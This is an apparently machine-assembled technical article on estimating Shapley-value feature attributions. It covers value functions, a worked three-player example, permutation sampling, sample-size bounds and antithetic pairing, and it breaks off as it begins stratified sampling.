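# Fast estimation of Shapley values: permutation sampling, variance reduction, feature grouping and learned explainers

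## What is being estimated and what it costs

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among those who took part in it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a contribution to game theory. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys its uses in machine learning, which include selecting features, valuing training data and weighing the models in an ensemble. The best-known use is explaining a single prediction. The Shapley values split the number a model returns among the features it was given, so that a bank can state how much of an applicant's risk score comes from the size of the loan and how much from its duration. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee gave this practice its common name, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in 2017, and a popular software package has the same name.

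Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Past about 20 features, reported Shapley values are estimates unless the model has some special structure.

### From a prediction to a game

A hypothetical credit model predicts the risk of default from the loan amount, the loan's duration and the applicant's savings. It predicts a 35% risk for one applicant, and its average prediction over a set of earlier customers is 20%. The Shapley values must divide the difference of 15 percentage points among the three inputs.

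In game-theoretic terms, the three features are *players*, and a *coalition* is a set of players that are present. The model gets the applicant's real values for the features that are present, while the others stay hidden. The *value function* v(S) is the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. It is 35% when all three are present and 20% when none are.

The coalitions in between take more thought. A game accepts any subset of players, but a credit model needs a number in every column, and as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out, a model only becomes a game once somebody decides what goes into the hidden columns. The simplest filler is a *baseline*, one fixed row b such as all zeros or the column averages:

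$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Here f is the model, x the applicant's row, and $\bar S$ the set of hidden features. A more common choice is a set B of *background rows*, usually a sample of the training data. Each row fills the hidden columns in turn, and v(S) is the average of the outputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

The literature calls this the marginal or interventional value function. SHAP's documentation gives a default maximum of 100 background rows and describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as reasonable.

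Filling from background rows ignores any connection between the present columns and the hidden ones, so it can pair a tiny loan with another customer's thirty-year term. The conditional value function avoids such rows by averaging only over hidden values that are plausible given the present ones, but it is much harder to compute. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which so few people in the data share exactly that there is almost nothing to average over. One solution is a masked-input surrogate, a network trained to imitate the explained model when some features are hidden. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional version, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the marginal version dominates in recent papers and in the most used software.

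Different fillers give different Shapley values, even when the values are computed exactly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies two inputs, applied to the row (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender coded as 0 or 1. Swapping the codes and adjusting the coefficients to keep every prediction the same changes the value for gender from 0 to −10 under an all-zeros baseline. They also describe a mortality model that does not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still give the index a lot of credit because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use, whereas marginal values would give it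 zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. Marginal values describe what the model's formula depends on, which is what one wants for debugging, while conditional values describe which features carry information about the output. One has to make this choice before estimation starts.

The scale of the output is part of the choice too. A logistic regression adds up its features' effects in log-odds, but the features interact when the output is a probability.

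### One value, two formulas

The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on who is already there. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions without i. With N for the set of all d players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

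The same number comes out of a different procedure. Line the players up in some *ordering* π, let them join one at a time, and record how much v changes when i arrives. Then average over all d! orderings:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi})\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players ahead of i.

A counting argument shows that the coalition formula and the average over orderings agree. For a coalition S that excludes i, the members of S can be arranged before i in |S|! ways, and the remaining d − |S| − 1 players can be arranged after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. So exactly the members of S come before i in |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the d! orderings, and that fraction is the weight of S in the coalition formula.

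Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. This means drawing the coalition's size uniformly from 0 to d − 1, then drawing uniformly among coalitions of that size. Weighting all coalitions equally gives the Banzhaf value instead.

The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. The values sum to v(all players) minus v(no players), which is called *efficiency*. A player whose arrival never changes v gets zero. Two players who always contribute the same amount get equal values. If one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of their values in those two games. Efficiency holds because the changes in v within any single ordering add up to this same difference, so the players' average changes do too.

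### A game small enough to do by hand

Let v start at 0 with nobody present. In the credit example this means subtracting the 20% average from every output, which leaves all marginal contributions as they were. Then v(S) is the sum of

- 4 if player 1 is present,
- 2 if player 2 is present,
- 6 if players 1 and 2 are both present,
- 3 if players 1, 2 and 3 are all present.

The loan amount (player 1) and the duration (player 2) each raise the risk a little on their own and much more together. Savings (player 3) matter only when both of the others are present. The *interaction order* of an effect is the number of players that must be present together to produce it, so the 6 has order two and the 3 has order three.

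Over the eight coalitions, v is 0 for nobody, 4 for {1}, 2 for {2}, 0 for {3}, 12 for {1, 2}, 4 for {1, 3}, 2 for {2, 3} and 15 for everyone. The six orderings give these marginal contributions:

| Ordering | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
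| 3, 2, 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| **Average** | **8** | **6** | **1** | **15** |

The coalition formula also gives 8 for player 1. Player 1 comes first in two of the six orderings, after only player 2 in one, after only player 3 in one, and last in two, so the weighted average of its marginal contributions is (2·4 + 1·10 + 1·4 + 2·13)/6 = 48/6. Weighting the four coalitions equally would instead give player 1's Banzhaf value, (4 + 10 + 4 + 13)/4 = 7.75. The three players' Banzhaf values are 7.75, 5.75 and 0.75, which add up to 14.25, while the Shapley values add up to 15.

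There is a shortcut when the effects are already known. The four properties require each effect to be split evenly among the players who produce it, so player 1 keeps its own 4, takes half of the 6 and a third of the 3, and ends with 8. Sarpong and Commey note that the proof of uniqueness works this way, since any game is a sum of such all-or-nothing effects. For a real model the effects are not known in advance, and recovering them exactly requires evaluating v for every coalition.

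### The bill

The unit of cost is the *evaluation*, one computation of v(S) for one coalition. An exact answer for d players takes 2^d of them, and the same 2^d serve all the players. (Going through the orderings instead saves nothing, as they pass through the same coalitions again and again; ten players have 3,628,800 orderings and 1,024 coalitions.)

An evaluation may itself take many model calls. With a single baseline it takes one. With 100 background rows it takes 100, which is where much of the running time goes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, report a real case: explaining 9,000 rows of a credit dataset with ten features, 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics card. That is roughly ten seconds a row, or about 10,700 model calls a second if every coalition went through every background row. At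 that speed, one exact explanation costs:

| Players | Evaluations | Model calls with 100 background rows | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 2.7 hours |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁹ | over 10⁶⁷ years |

SHAP's guidance is that its exact routine works well with fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background, and Sarpong and Commey put the general limit at 20. An image cut into a 16-by-16 grid has 256 features. Faster hardware raises the limit by only a feature or two per generation, because doubling the speed allows only one more feature.

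Published budgets can be compared only if they use the same unit. Hwang and colleagues ran two estimators from the SHAP package with the same numerical budget, but warned that the two count different things. Even when two methods use the same number of evaluations, one can make 100 times as many model calls as the other if it fills hidden features from a background sample and the other uses a single baseline.

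Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some models. For a linear model with the marginal value function, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from the background mean. The TreeSHAP algorithms compute exact values for tree ensembles with numerical outputs, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for Gaussian processes, product-kernel models and graph neural networks. Other models need estimation. These include models that can only be queried from outside and the ordinary neural networks for which Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that exact computation is hard even with a single baseline.

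### What it means for an estimate to be off

An estimator that draws orderings or coalitions at random returns a different answer on every run. Write $\hat\phi_i$ for its answer and $\phi_i$ for the exact value. The *bias* is the gap between the average answer over many runs and the exact value, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i$. The *variance* measures how far single runs scatter around their own average. The *mean squared error* is the average of $(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2$, and it splits cleanly:

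$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

An estimator is *consistent* if its answer converges to the exact value as the number of samples grows.

The three-player game shows how bias and variance can differ. Suppose we estimate player 1's value from one ordering drawn at random. The estimate is 4, 10 or 13, with probabilities 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6. Its mean is 8, the true value, so it is unbiased, and its variance and mean squared error are both 17. Always using the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives 4 every time, with no variance, a bias of −4 and a slightly lower mean squared error of 16. But averaging n independent random orderings reduces the mean squared error to 17/n, while repeating the fixed ordering leaves it at 16, so getting identical values on every run does not show that a method is accurate.

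Bias does not always matter this much. KernelSHAP, the estimator from Lundberg and Lee's paper, fits a weighted linear regression to sampled coalitions. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) proved that it is consistent but could not prove that it is unbiased, so they measured its bias and variance. They ran it 250 times on one prediction from a census-income dataset, and nearly all of the error was variance. They took the "true" values from a very long sampling run, as is common when no exact algorithm applies, so the measured error is only as accurate as those values.

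All of these quantities compare an estimate with its own target, so they don't show whether the target was the right one. TreeSHAP, for example, draws no random samples of coalitions, yet it has two versions that disagree. One fills in hidden features from background rows, and the other uses counts stored in the tree during training, so more computation will not make them agree. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that the version with stored counts can explain two equivalent trees differently.

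*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent a hidden feature. It computed all eight with the same kind of trained network, so that estimator effects would not be mistaken for differences between definitions. The networks' estimates stayed close to high-sample reference values, but the definitions still ranked the features differently. In 3,735 case reviews, by participants who included professional fraud analysts, none of the eight made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, though explanations did make the reviewers more confident. Low estimation error is therefore useful, but it is not evidence that the explanation helps anyone.

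Whether the background sample adds error depends on how the target is defined. A sample of 100 rows adds no error if those particular rows define the target, but it adds variance if the target is defined by the whole training set and the rows are a random draw from it. Hwang and colleagues reran one explanation pipeline on a loan refusal, with the same trained model and the same applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. They varied the background sample between runs but could not fully control the random choice of coalitions, so the difference can't be attributed to the background alone. Summarising the training data by cluster centres (k-means) made the runs agree better, but could move the values far from those computed with the full training set. Relative to the full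 training set, this is lower variance with added bias. The same values could be called accurate if the cluster centres had been declared the background from the start.

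## Estimating by random orderings: the procedure and the sample size

A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all d! orderings of the players. *Permutation sampling* estimates this by averaging over a random sample of the orderings. It needs only the model's outputs, and papers on faster estimators often use it as the baseline.

### One pass through the players

To explain one input:

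1. Draw an ordering of the d players, with all d! orderings equally likely.
2. Evaluate v for the empty coalition.
3. Add the players one at a time in the drawn order, and evaluate v after each arrival.
4. Record the change in v at each arrival as that player's marginal contribution.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for n orderings, then average each player's n contributions.

This is the ordering formula for the Shapley value, with the n drawn orderings in place of all d!.

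In the three-player game, suppose the first draw is the ordering 2, 3, 1. As the players join in that order, the value rises from 0 to 2, stays at 2 and then rises to 15, so player 2 gets 2, player 3 gets 0 and player 1 gets 13. If the second draw is 1, 2, 3, player 1 gets 4, player 2 gets 8 and player 3 gets 3. After two draws, the averages for players 1, 2 and 3 are 8.5, 5 and 1.5, while the exact values are 8, 6 and 1.

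One pass yields a contribution for every player and takes only d + 1 evaluations, because the value after one player arrives is also the value before the next one does. The pseudocode in the survey by Rozemberczki and colleagues evaluates two coalitions per player, or 2d per ordering. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, point out that reusing the previous value roughly halves this.

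The estimate is unbiased because every ordering is equally likely. A player's expected contribution in one random pass is therefore its average contribution over all d! orderings, which is the Shapley value by definition. Averaging n passes doesn't change this expectation, so the result holds for any model and any n.

The changes along any ordering have the same total, so every pass satisfies efficiency and the players' errors sum to zero. For example, the two passes above overestimate players 1 and 3 by 0.5 each and underestimate player 2 by 1. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual estimates are accurate, since even a single pass has a correct total and can miss player 1's value by 5.

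### From the Electoral College to single predictions

The method predates its use on machine learning models by half a century. In 1960, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random sampling to analyse the US Electoral College as a game, in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*. The players are the states, and a coalition wins if it has a majority of the electoral votes. A state's value is the share of orderings in which adding it to the states before it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) then found a way to compute the values of the 51-player game exactly. Both the sampled and exact values showed that the system favours the larger states. The exact calculation was possible because a coalition's worth in a voting game depends only on its total number of votes. A black-box model has no such structure, so users of permutation sampling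 can rarely check their estimates this way.

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, turned the idea into a general method for cooperative games and analysed its statistical properties. The method is polynomial because, for a fixed number of orderings, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to d rather than doubling with each added player. The method also covers semivalues, a family of averages of marginal contributions that includes the Banzhaf value.

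Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied sampling to single predictions. Their earlier method retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 method keeps the trained classifier and averages its output over the possible values of the hidden features.

They illustrate the need for subsets with the expression "1 OR 1". The average output is ¾ with both inputs hidden and 1 with both present, so the difference to divide between the inputs is ¼. The general explanation methods of the time hid only one input at a time, which leaves the output at 1, so they gave both inputs zero. When the inputs are revealed in order, the first raises the output from ¾ to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orderings gives each input ⅛.

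### The standard error

A player's contributions in separate passes are independent draws from the same distribution. Call its variance σᵢ². The sum of n independent draws has variance nσᵢ², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The estimate therefore has variance σᵢ²/n and a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the running game, the contributions of players 1 and 2 each have a variance of 17, and player 3's have a variance of 2. With 100 orderings, the standard errors are √17/10 ≈ 0.41 for players 1 and 2 and √2/10 ≈ 0.14 for player 3. Player 3's error is the smallest in absolute terms but the largest relative to its value, at 14% compared with 5% for player 1. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many orderings, which is the reason to try choosing the orderings better, for instance by pairing each with its reverse.

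For a real model, σᵢ is unknown, but we can estimate it from the recorded contributions without any further evaluations. This requires only running sums of the contributions and of their squares.

The size of σᵢ depends on interactions. If the players' effects add up, a player contributes the same amount wherever it stands in the ordering, so σᵢ is zero and one pass gives the exact answer. Mitchell and colleagues left linear models out of their experiments for this reason. On some datasets they also saw less difference between sampling schemes for a small neural network than for boosted trees, which they suggest may be because the network has weaker high-order interactions. The number of players does not appear in the formula. Each pass takes more computation with 256 features than with 10, but more passes are needed only if the extra features change σᵢ or the required accuracy.

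### How many orderings

Suppose the output is a probability, so every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, and we want the estimate to be within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% probability. Two standard calculations of the required sample size give very different results.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded draws strays far from its expectation. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

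$$n \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where r is the width of the range of the contributions. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, give this bound for permutation sampling and credit it to Maleki and colleagues. Here r is 2, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and the bound comes to about 73,800 orderings.

It is easy to get r wrong. When the players are training examples and v is a model's accuracy, r should be 2 unless the contributions are known never to change sign, because adding an example can lower accuracy by as much as 1 or raise it by as much as 1. Wu and colleagues set r to 1 for this case because accuracy lies between 0 and 1. With r equal to 2, the required n is four times larger.

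The other calculation uses the central limit theorem, by which the average of many draws is approximately normal. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, so

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_i}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 0.1 this gives 385 orderings.

A factor of 100 in the 192-fold gap comes from the variance. Hoeffding's bound uses only the range, so it has to cover the worst distribution between −1 and 1, which is that of a player that contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. That player has a standard deviation of 1, so its variance is 100 times the one used in the earlier normal calculation, and the same calculation gives 38,416 orderings for it. The remaining factor of 1.9 arises because Hoeffding's bound holds for every distribution and every n, while the normal calculation relies on an approximation for large n.

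If the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee that holds at any sample size rather than only in the limit. It requires σᵢ²/(δε²) orderings, or 2,000 here. Rozemberczki and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe Castro and colleagues' error bounds as asymptotic and Maleki and colleagues' as valid at any sample size. The latter use Chebyshev's inequality when the variance is known and Hoeffding's when the range is known.

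In practice most people will use the normal calculation with an estimated σᵢ, and it usually works. It fails when large contributions are rare. For example, a player that adds 1 in one ordering out of 50 and nothing in the rest has a value of 0.02. There is a 36% chance that 50 trial orderings all give a contribution of zero. The estimated standard deviation is then zero too, so the formula requires no more orderings, even though the error is twice the tolerance.

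All of these sample sizes concern one player. With 256 players and a 95% guarantee for each, one should expect about 13 estimates outside the tolerance. To make the guarantee cover all d players at once, divide δ by d before calculating n. The probabilities of the separate failures then add up to at most δ, and this is true even though the players share their orderings and their errors are dependent. For an error of 0.01 with 95% probability, the required orderings are approximately:

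| Players covered at once | Hoeffding, contributions from −1 to 1 | Chebyshev, σ = 0.1 | Normal approximation, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73,800 | 2,000 | 385 |
| 10 | 119,800 | 20,000 | 788 |
| 256 | 184,700 | 512,000 | 1,390 |

Hoeffding's bound grows only with the logarithm of d, so covering 256 players takes 2.5 times as many orderings as covering one. Chebyshev's bound grows in proportion to d and becomes the largest of the three.

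A fixed tolerance can also be the wrong target when there are many players. If 256 players divide a total of at most 1, their average value is at most 0.004, and an error of 0.01 would be more than twice that. Wu and colleagues had this problem with FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They estimated the values of 20 training images 50 times, using 1,000 orderings each time, and still judged the scatter too large compared with the values.

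Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out how this scales when the players are dataset owners who pool their data. As the number of owners I grows, the value of one owner's dataset typically shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I. For the relative error to vanish, their theorem requires the number of orderings to grow faster than I²/(log I)², which rises about 44-fold between 100 and 1,000 owners. That requirement is probably too strict. In a synthetic population of up to 3,500 owners, the error of permutation sampling fell faster than the reference rate, which they attribute to the theory's use of a worst-case variance. One more dataset makes little difference to a large pool, so most contributions in a random ordering are small and the actual variance falls as owners join. The variance may not fall in this way when the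 players are features. In the running example, players 1 and 2 contribute most when they join late, because the interactions need the other players to be present.

### Spending more on the players that vary most

Since the error depends on σᵢ, equal sample sizes waste effort on players whose contributions hardly vary. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give more samples to the features with higher variance. The logic is simple to derive. If player i has mᵢ contributions of its own, the expected squared errors of all the players sum to Σσᵢ²/mᵢ, and one more contribution for player i lowers this sum by

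$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i} - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i+1} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i(m_i+1)}$$

The next sample should go to the player for which this reduction is largest, using variances estimated from the samples so far. In the long run, each player's sample size becomes proportional to its standard deviation.

However, the players no longer share passes under the adaptive rule, so each contribution takes two evaluations, compared with slightly more than one in a full pass. In the running game, 600 evaluations are enough for 150 full passes, and the variances of the three estimates then sum to 36/150 = 0.24. The same 600 evaluations give only 300 separate contributions, and the variances sum to 0.31 even when these are divided among the players in the best way. So the adaptive rule does worse here, although player 3's contributions vary much less than the others'.

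Sampling features separately works better than full passes when most features hardly matter. Suppose only 20 of 256 features have any variance, and all 20 have the same amount. With 25,700 evaluations, sampling those 20 separately gives a total variance 6.4 times lower than 100 full passes, not counting the evaluations needed to identify them.

The rule can also go wrong in the trial phase. Player 3 in the running game contributes 3 in a third of the orderings and 0 otherwise, so three trial samples are all zero 30% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, and the rule never samples it again. Setting a large minimum number of samples for every player reduces this risk. Sampling players separately also loses exact efficiency, because their contributions no longer come from the same orderings.

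### What a pass costs, and ways to make it cheaper

Mitchell and colleagues timed permutation sampling on ResNet50, an image classifier, dividing each image into 256 tiles and painting hidden tiles black. The 100 orderings required 100 × 257 = 25,700 evaluations and took about 40 seconds on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. Drawing the orderings took about a thousandth of a second, and running the model took practically all the rest. These figures are from 2021 and current hardware is faster, but running the model should still take nearly all the time.

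At that speed, the 385 orderings of the normal calculation would take 2.6 minutes and the 73,800 of Hoeffding's bound more than eight hours. (Mitchell and colleagues explained log-odds rather than probabilities. Log-odds have no fixed range, so Hoeffding's bound could not even be applied without first establishing one.)

The black fill is a single baseline, so each evaluation was one model call. With 100 background rows, the same 100 orderings would need 2.57 million calls. Drawing a random background row b with each ordering, and using only that row for the whole pass, brings a pass back to d + 1 model calls. The estimate still has the right expectation because it averages over random rows as well as random orderings, but its variance is higher. The contributions in a pass sum to f(x) − f(b), which changes from row to row, so the total is correct only on average.

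Evaluating coalitions in batches saves time without affecting the estimate. Drawing the orderings determines all the coalitions to evaluate, and no evaluation depends on the result of another, so a graphics card can process hundreds of coalitions together.

Caching means storing v(S) and looking it up when the same coalition turns up again. The empty and the full coalition occur in every pass, so they need only one evaluation each. For the others, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, calculate how quickly repeats build up. A particular coalition of size s appears in a random ordering with probability 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. After n orderings, the expected number of different coalitions is therefore

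$$\sum_{s=0}^{d}\binom{d}{s}\left[1-\left(1-\binom{d}{s}^{-1}\right)^{n}\right]$$

For ten players and 100 orderings, the formula gives about 481 different coalitions among the 1,100 that the passes go through, so a cache saves more than half of the evaluations. For 256 players and 100 orderings, it saves only about 230 of 25,700, mostly repeats of the empty and full coalitions. Caching is therefore worthwhile for small games, where exact calculation is also feasible. It also requires v(S) to be the same each time it is evaluated, so it can't be used when each pass draws a new background row.

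Truncation stops a pass once v is close to v(all players) and records zero for everyone who has not yet joined. This biases the estimate, but it saves computation, which is useful when evaluations take a lot of compute and players who join late rarely matter. Suppose the passes in the running game stop as soon as v is within 3 of the full value of 15. The orderings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 reach 12 after two players and stop, so player 3 is never credited with the 3 it would have added. Its estimate converges to 0 instead of 1, and the three values sum to 14 instead of 15.

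Truncation can cause a large bias even when the tolerance is tight. If the last two players would add 5 and then subtract 5, v already equals its final value before they join, so the pass stops and both contributions are counted as zero. This is a greater risk in feature attribution, where predictions often rise and fall as features are added, than in games where each new player helps a little less than the last. Truncation also makes batching harder, because each evaluation must finish before the procedure can decide whether to run the next.

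## Getting more accuracy from the same number of orderings

The standard error σᵢ/√n of permutation sampling assumes independent orderings. Drawing them independently wastes evaluations, because several orderings in a row may by chance put player 1 before the players it interacts with. Choosing orderings whose errors offset each other can give a much smaller error with the same number of evaluations.

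### An ordering and its reverse

*Antithetic sampling* uses every random ordering together with its reverse. Let X be a player's marginal contribution in the ordering and Y its contribution in the reverse. The reverse of a uniformly random ordering is also uniformly random, so X and Y have the same mean φᵢ and the same variance σᵢ², and their average is unbiased. If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the variance of the average is

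$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X+Y}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 + 2\rho\sigma_i^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}(1+\rho)$$

Two independent orderings would give σᵢ²/2. Pairing therefore helps when ρ is negative, and a single pair is exact when ρ is −1.

The running game has six orderings and so three pairs, with these averages:

| Ordering and its reverse | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
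| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 8.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| **Exact value** | **8** | **6** | **1** |

For player 1, the variance of a pair's average is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.5, compared with 17/2 = 8.5 for the average of two independent orderings. The correlation within a pair is −16/17. Sampling 100 orderings as 50 pairs instead of independently reduces player 1's standard error from 0.41 to 0.10, and independent sampling would need 1,700 orderings to match that. Player 3 gains much less, because pairing reduces its variance only from 1 to 0.5.

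All three players end up with the same variance because the three-way interaction causes all of the remaining error. Players 1 and 2 together produce an effect of 6, and whichever of them joins second gets all of it. Reversing the ordering swaps which one that is, so each averages 3 over the two orderings, which is its exact share. Effects that a player produces alone don't depend on the ordering. Pairing an ordering with its reverse therefore gives exact Shapley values in any game with no interactions among three or more players.

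The effect of 3 that needs all three players goes to whoever joins last. Averaging an ordering with its reverse gives the first and last players 1.5 each and the middle player 0, while each player's exact share is 1.

The same reasoning covers larger interactions. An all-or-nothing effect among k players goes to the last of them to join, so over a pair of orderings it goes once to the last and once to the first. A given player is at one of these ends with probability 2/k. Working out the variance gives

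$$\frac{\text{variance with a pair}}{\text{variance with two independent orderings}} = \frac{k-2}{k-1}$$

This ratio is 0 for k = 2, 1/2 for k = 3 and 8/9 for k = 10, so pairing removes the error from two-way interactions but does little to reduce the error from ten-way interactions.

If each pass fills the hidden columns from its own randomly drawn background row, the two passes of a pair should use the same row. The pair is then exact for that row's game if the game has no interactions among more than two features, and only the differences between rows add variance.

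### Why it works: odd and even games

Antithetic sampling was in use for years before anyone explained its success for games with higher-order interactions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supply an explanation by splitting the value function in two. Write S^c for the complement of S, the set of all players who are not in S. Then

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

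The two parts, v_odd and v_even, add up to v. The odd part changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and the even part stays the same. The Shapley values of v_even are all zero, so the Shapley values of v depend only on v_odd.

The proof is short when told in terms of orderings. Suppose the players in S come before player i and those in T come after. In the reverse ordering, T comes before i. The complement of S ∪ {i} is T, and the complement of T ∪ {i} is S. Player i's contribution to the even part in the reverse ordering is therefore

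$$v_{\text{even}}(T \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{even}}(T) = v_{\text{even}}(S) - v_{\text{even}}(S \cup \{i\})$$

which is minus its contribution in the original ordering. The even part cancels within every pair, so its average over all orderings is zero. The same substitution in the odd part gives two equal contributions. The average over a pair is thus exactly what one ordering would give if v were replaced by v_odd.

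In the running game, v_odd is 1 for {1} and −7.5 for the empty coalition, so player 1 contributes 8.5 when it joins first. It contributes 7 when it joins second and 8.5 when it joins last. These contributions are the pair averages in the table above.

The split also gives an exact condition for when pairing an ordering with its reverse improves accuracy. Reversing an ordering flips the sign of a player's even contribution and leaves the odd one unchanged, so the two are uncorrelated and σᵢ² is the sum of their variances. Averaging over a pair removes the even variance but keeps all of the odd variance, while averaging over two independent orderings halves both. Pairing is therefore more accurate exactly when the even variance is larger than the odd variance. The even and odd variances are 16.5 and 0.5 for player 1, and 1.5 and 0.5 for player 3.

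Pairing each ordering with its reverse increases the variance when the odd part of v dominates, at worst doubling it compared with the same number of independent orderings. The variance doubles in majority voting when ties are impossible. A coalition then wins exactly when its complement loses, so v is odd apart from a constant. The voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one does the same in the reverse ordering, so the second pass repeats the result of the first. Antithetic sampling would therefore have been nearly useless for Mann and Shapley's Electoral College estimates.

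One can check whether pairing each ordering with its reverse reduces variance for a given model, without further evaluations, by computing the correlation between each player's forward and reverse contributions over the first few dozen pairs. If the correlation is positive, independent orderings are the better choice for that player.

Fumagalli and colleagues state their theorem for a different procedure, which samples coalitions in complementary pairs and fits a weighted regression to their values. They prove that the fit then separates into one regression for the odd part and another for the even part, and that the even one does not affect the Shapley values. Pairing coalitions this way is closely related to pairing an ordering with its reverse, because the coalitions formed along an ordering are the complements of those formed along its reverse.

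They also describe v as a sum of parity functions, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of players from some set T is present. Such a function is odd when T has an odd number of members, so pairing removes the terms for which T has an even number of members and leaves the rest. As a result, a regression on paired samples returns the same Shapley values with terms up to order three as with terms up to order four. Mayer and Wüthrich had shown in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP is exact up to order two but left the higher orders open.

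Pairing does not always reduce error in regression either, according to the OddSHAP paper. With a budget of m coalitions, the fit has m/2 paired observations instead of m independent ones, which raises the variance of the fitted coefficients. In the paper's test with 10,000 coalitions, however, the unpaired versions had larger errors on all datasets. The test covered tree ensembles on tabular data, an image transformer and a text classifier. These results are for OddSHAP, an estimator that fits only the odd part, so they are stronger evidence about regression than about orderings.

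### Sampling each position separately

Much of the variation in a player's contributions comes from its position in the ordering. Player 1 always contributes 4 when it joins first and 13 when it joins last. Its contribution varies only in the middle position, where it is 10 after player 2 and 4 after player 3. When orderings are sampled independently, player 1 might come last in 40 of 100 instead of the expected 33 or so, and this imbalance adds error to the estimate.

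*Stratified sampling* fixes how often each position occurs. It divides the contributions into classes called *strata*, samples each stratum separately, and averages the stratum means. Position is the usual criterion, and it is equivalent to the number of players who have already joined. Tamine and colleagues write the estimator for player i as

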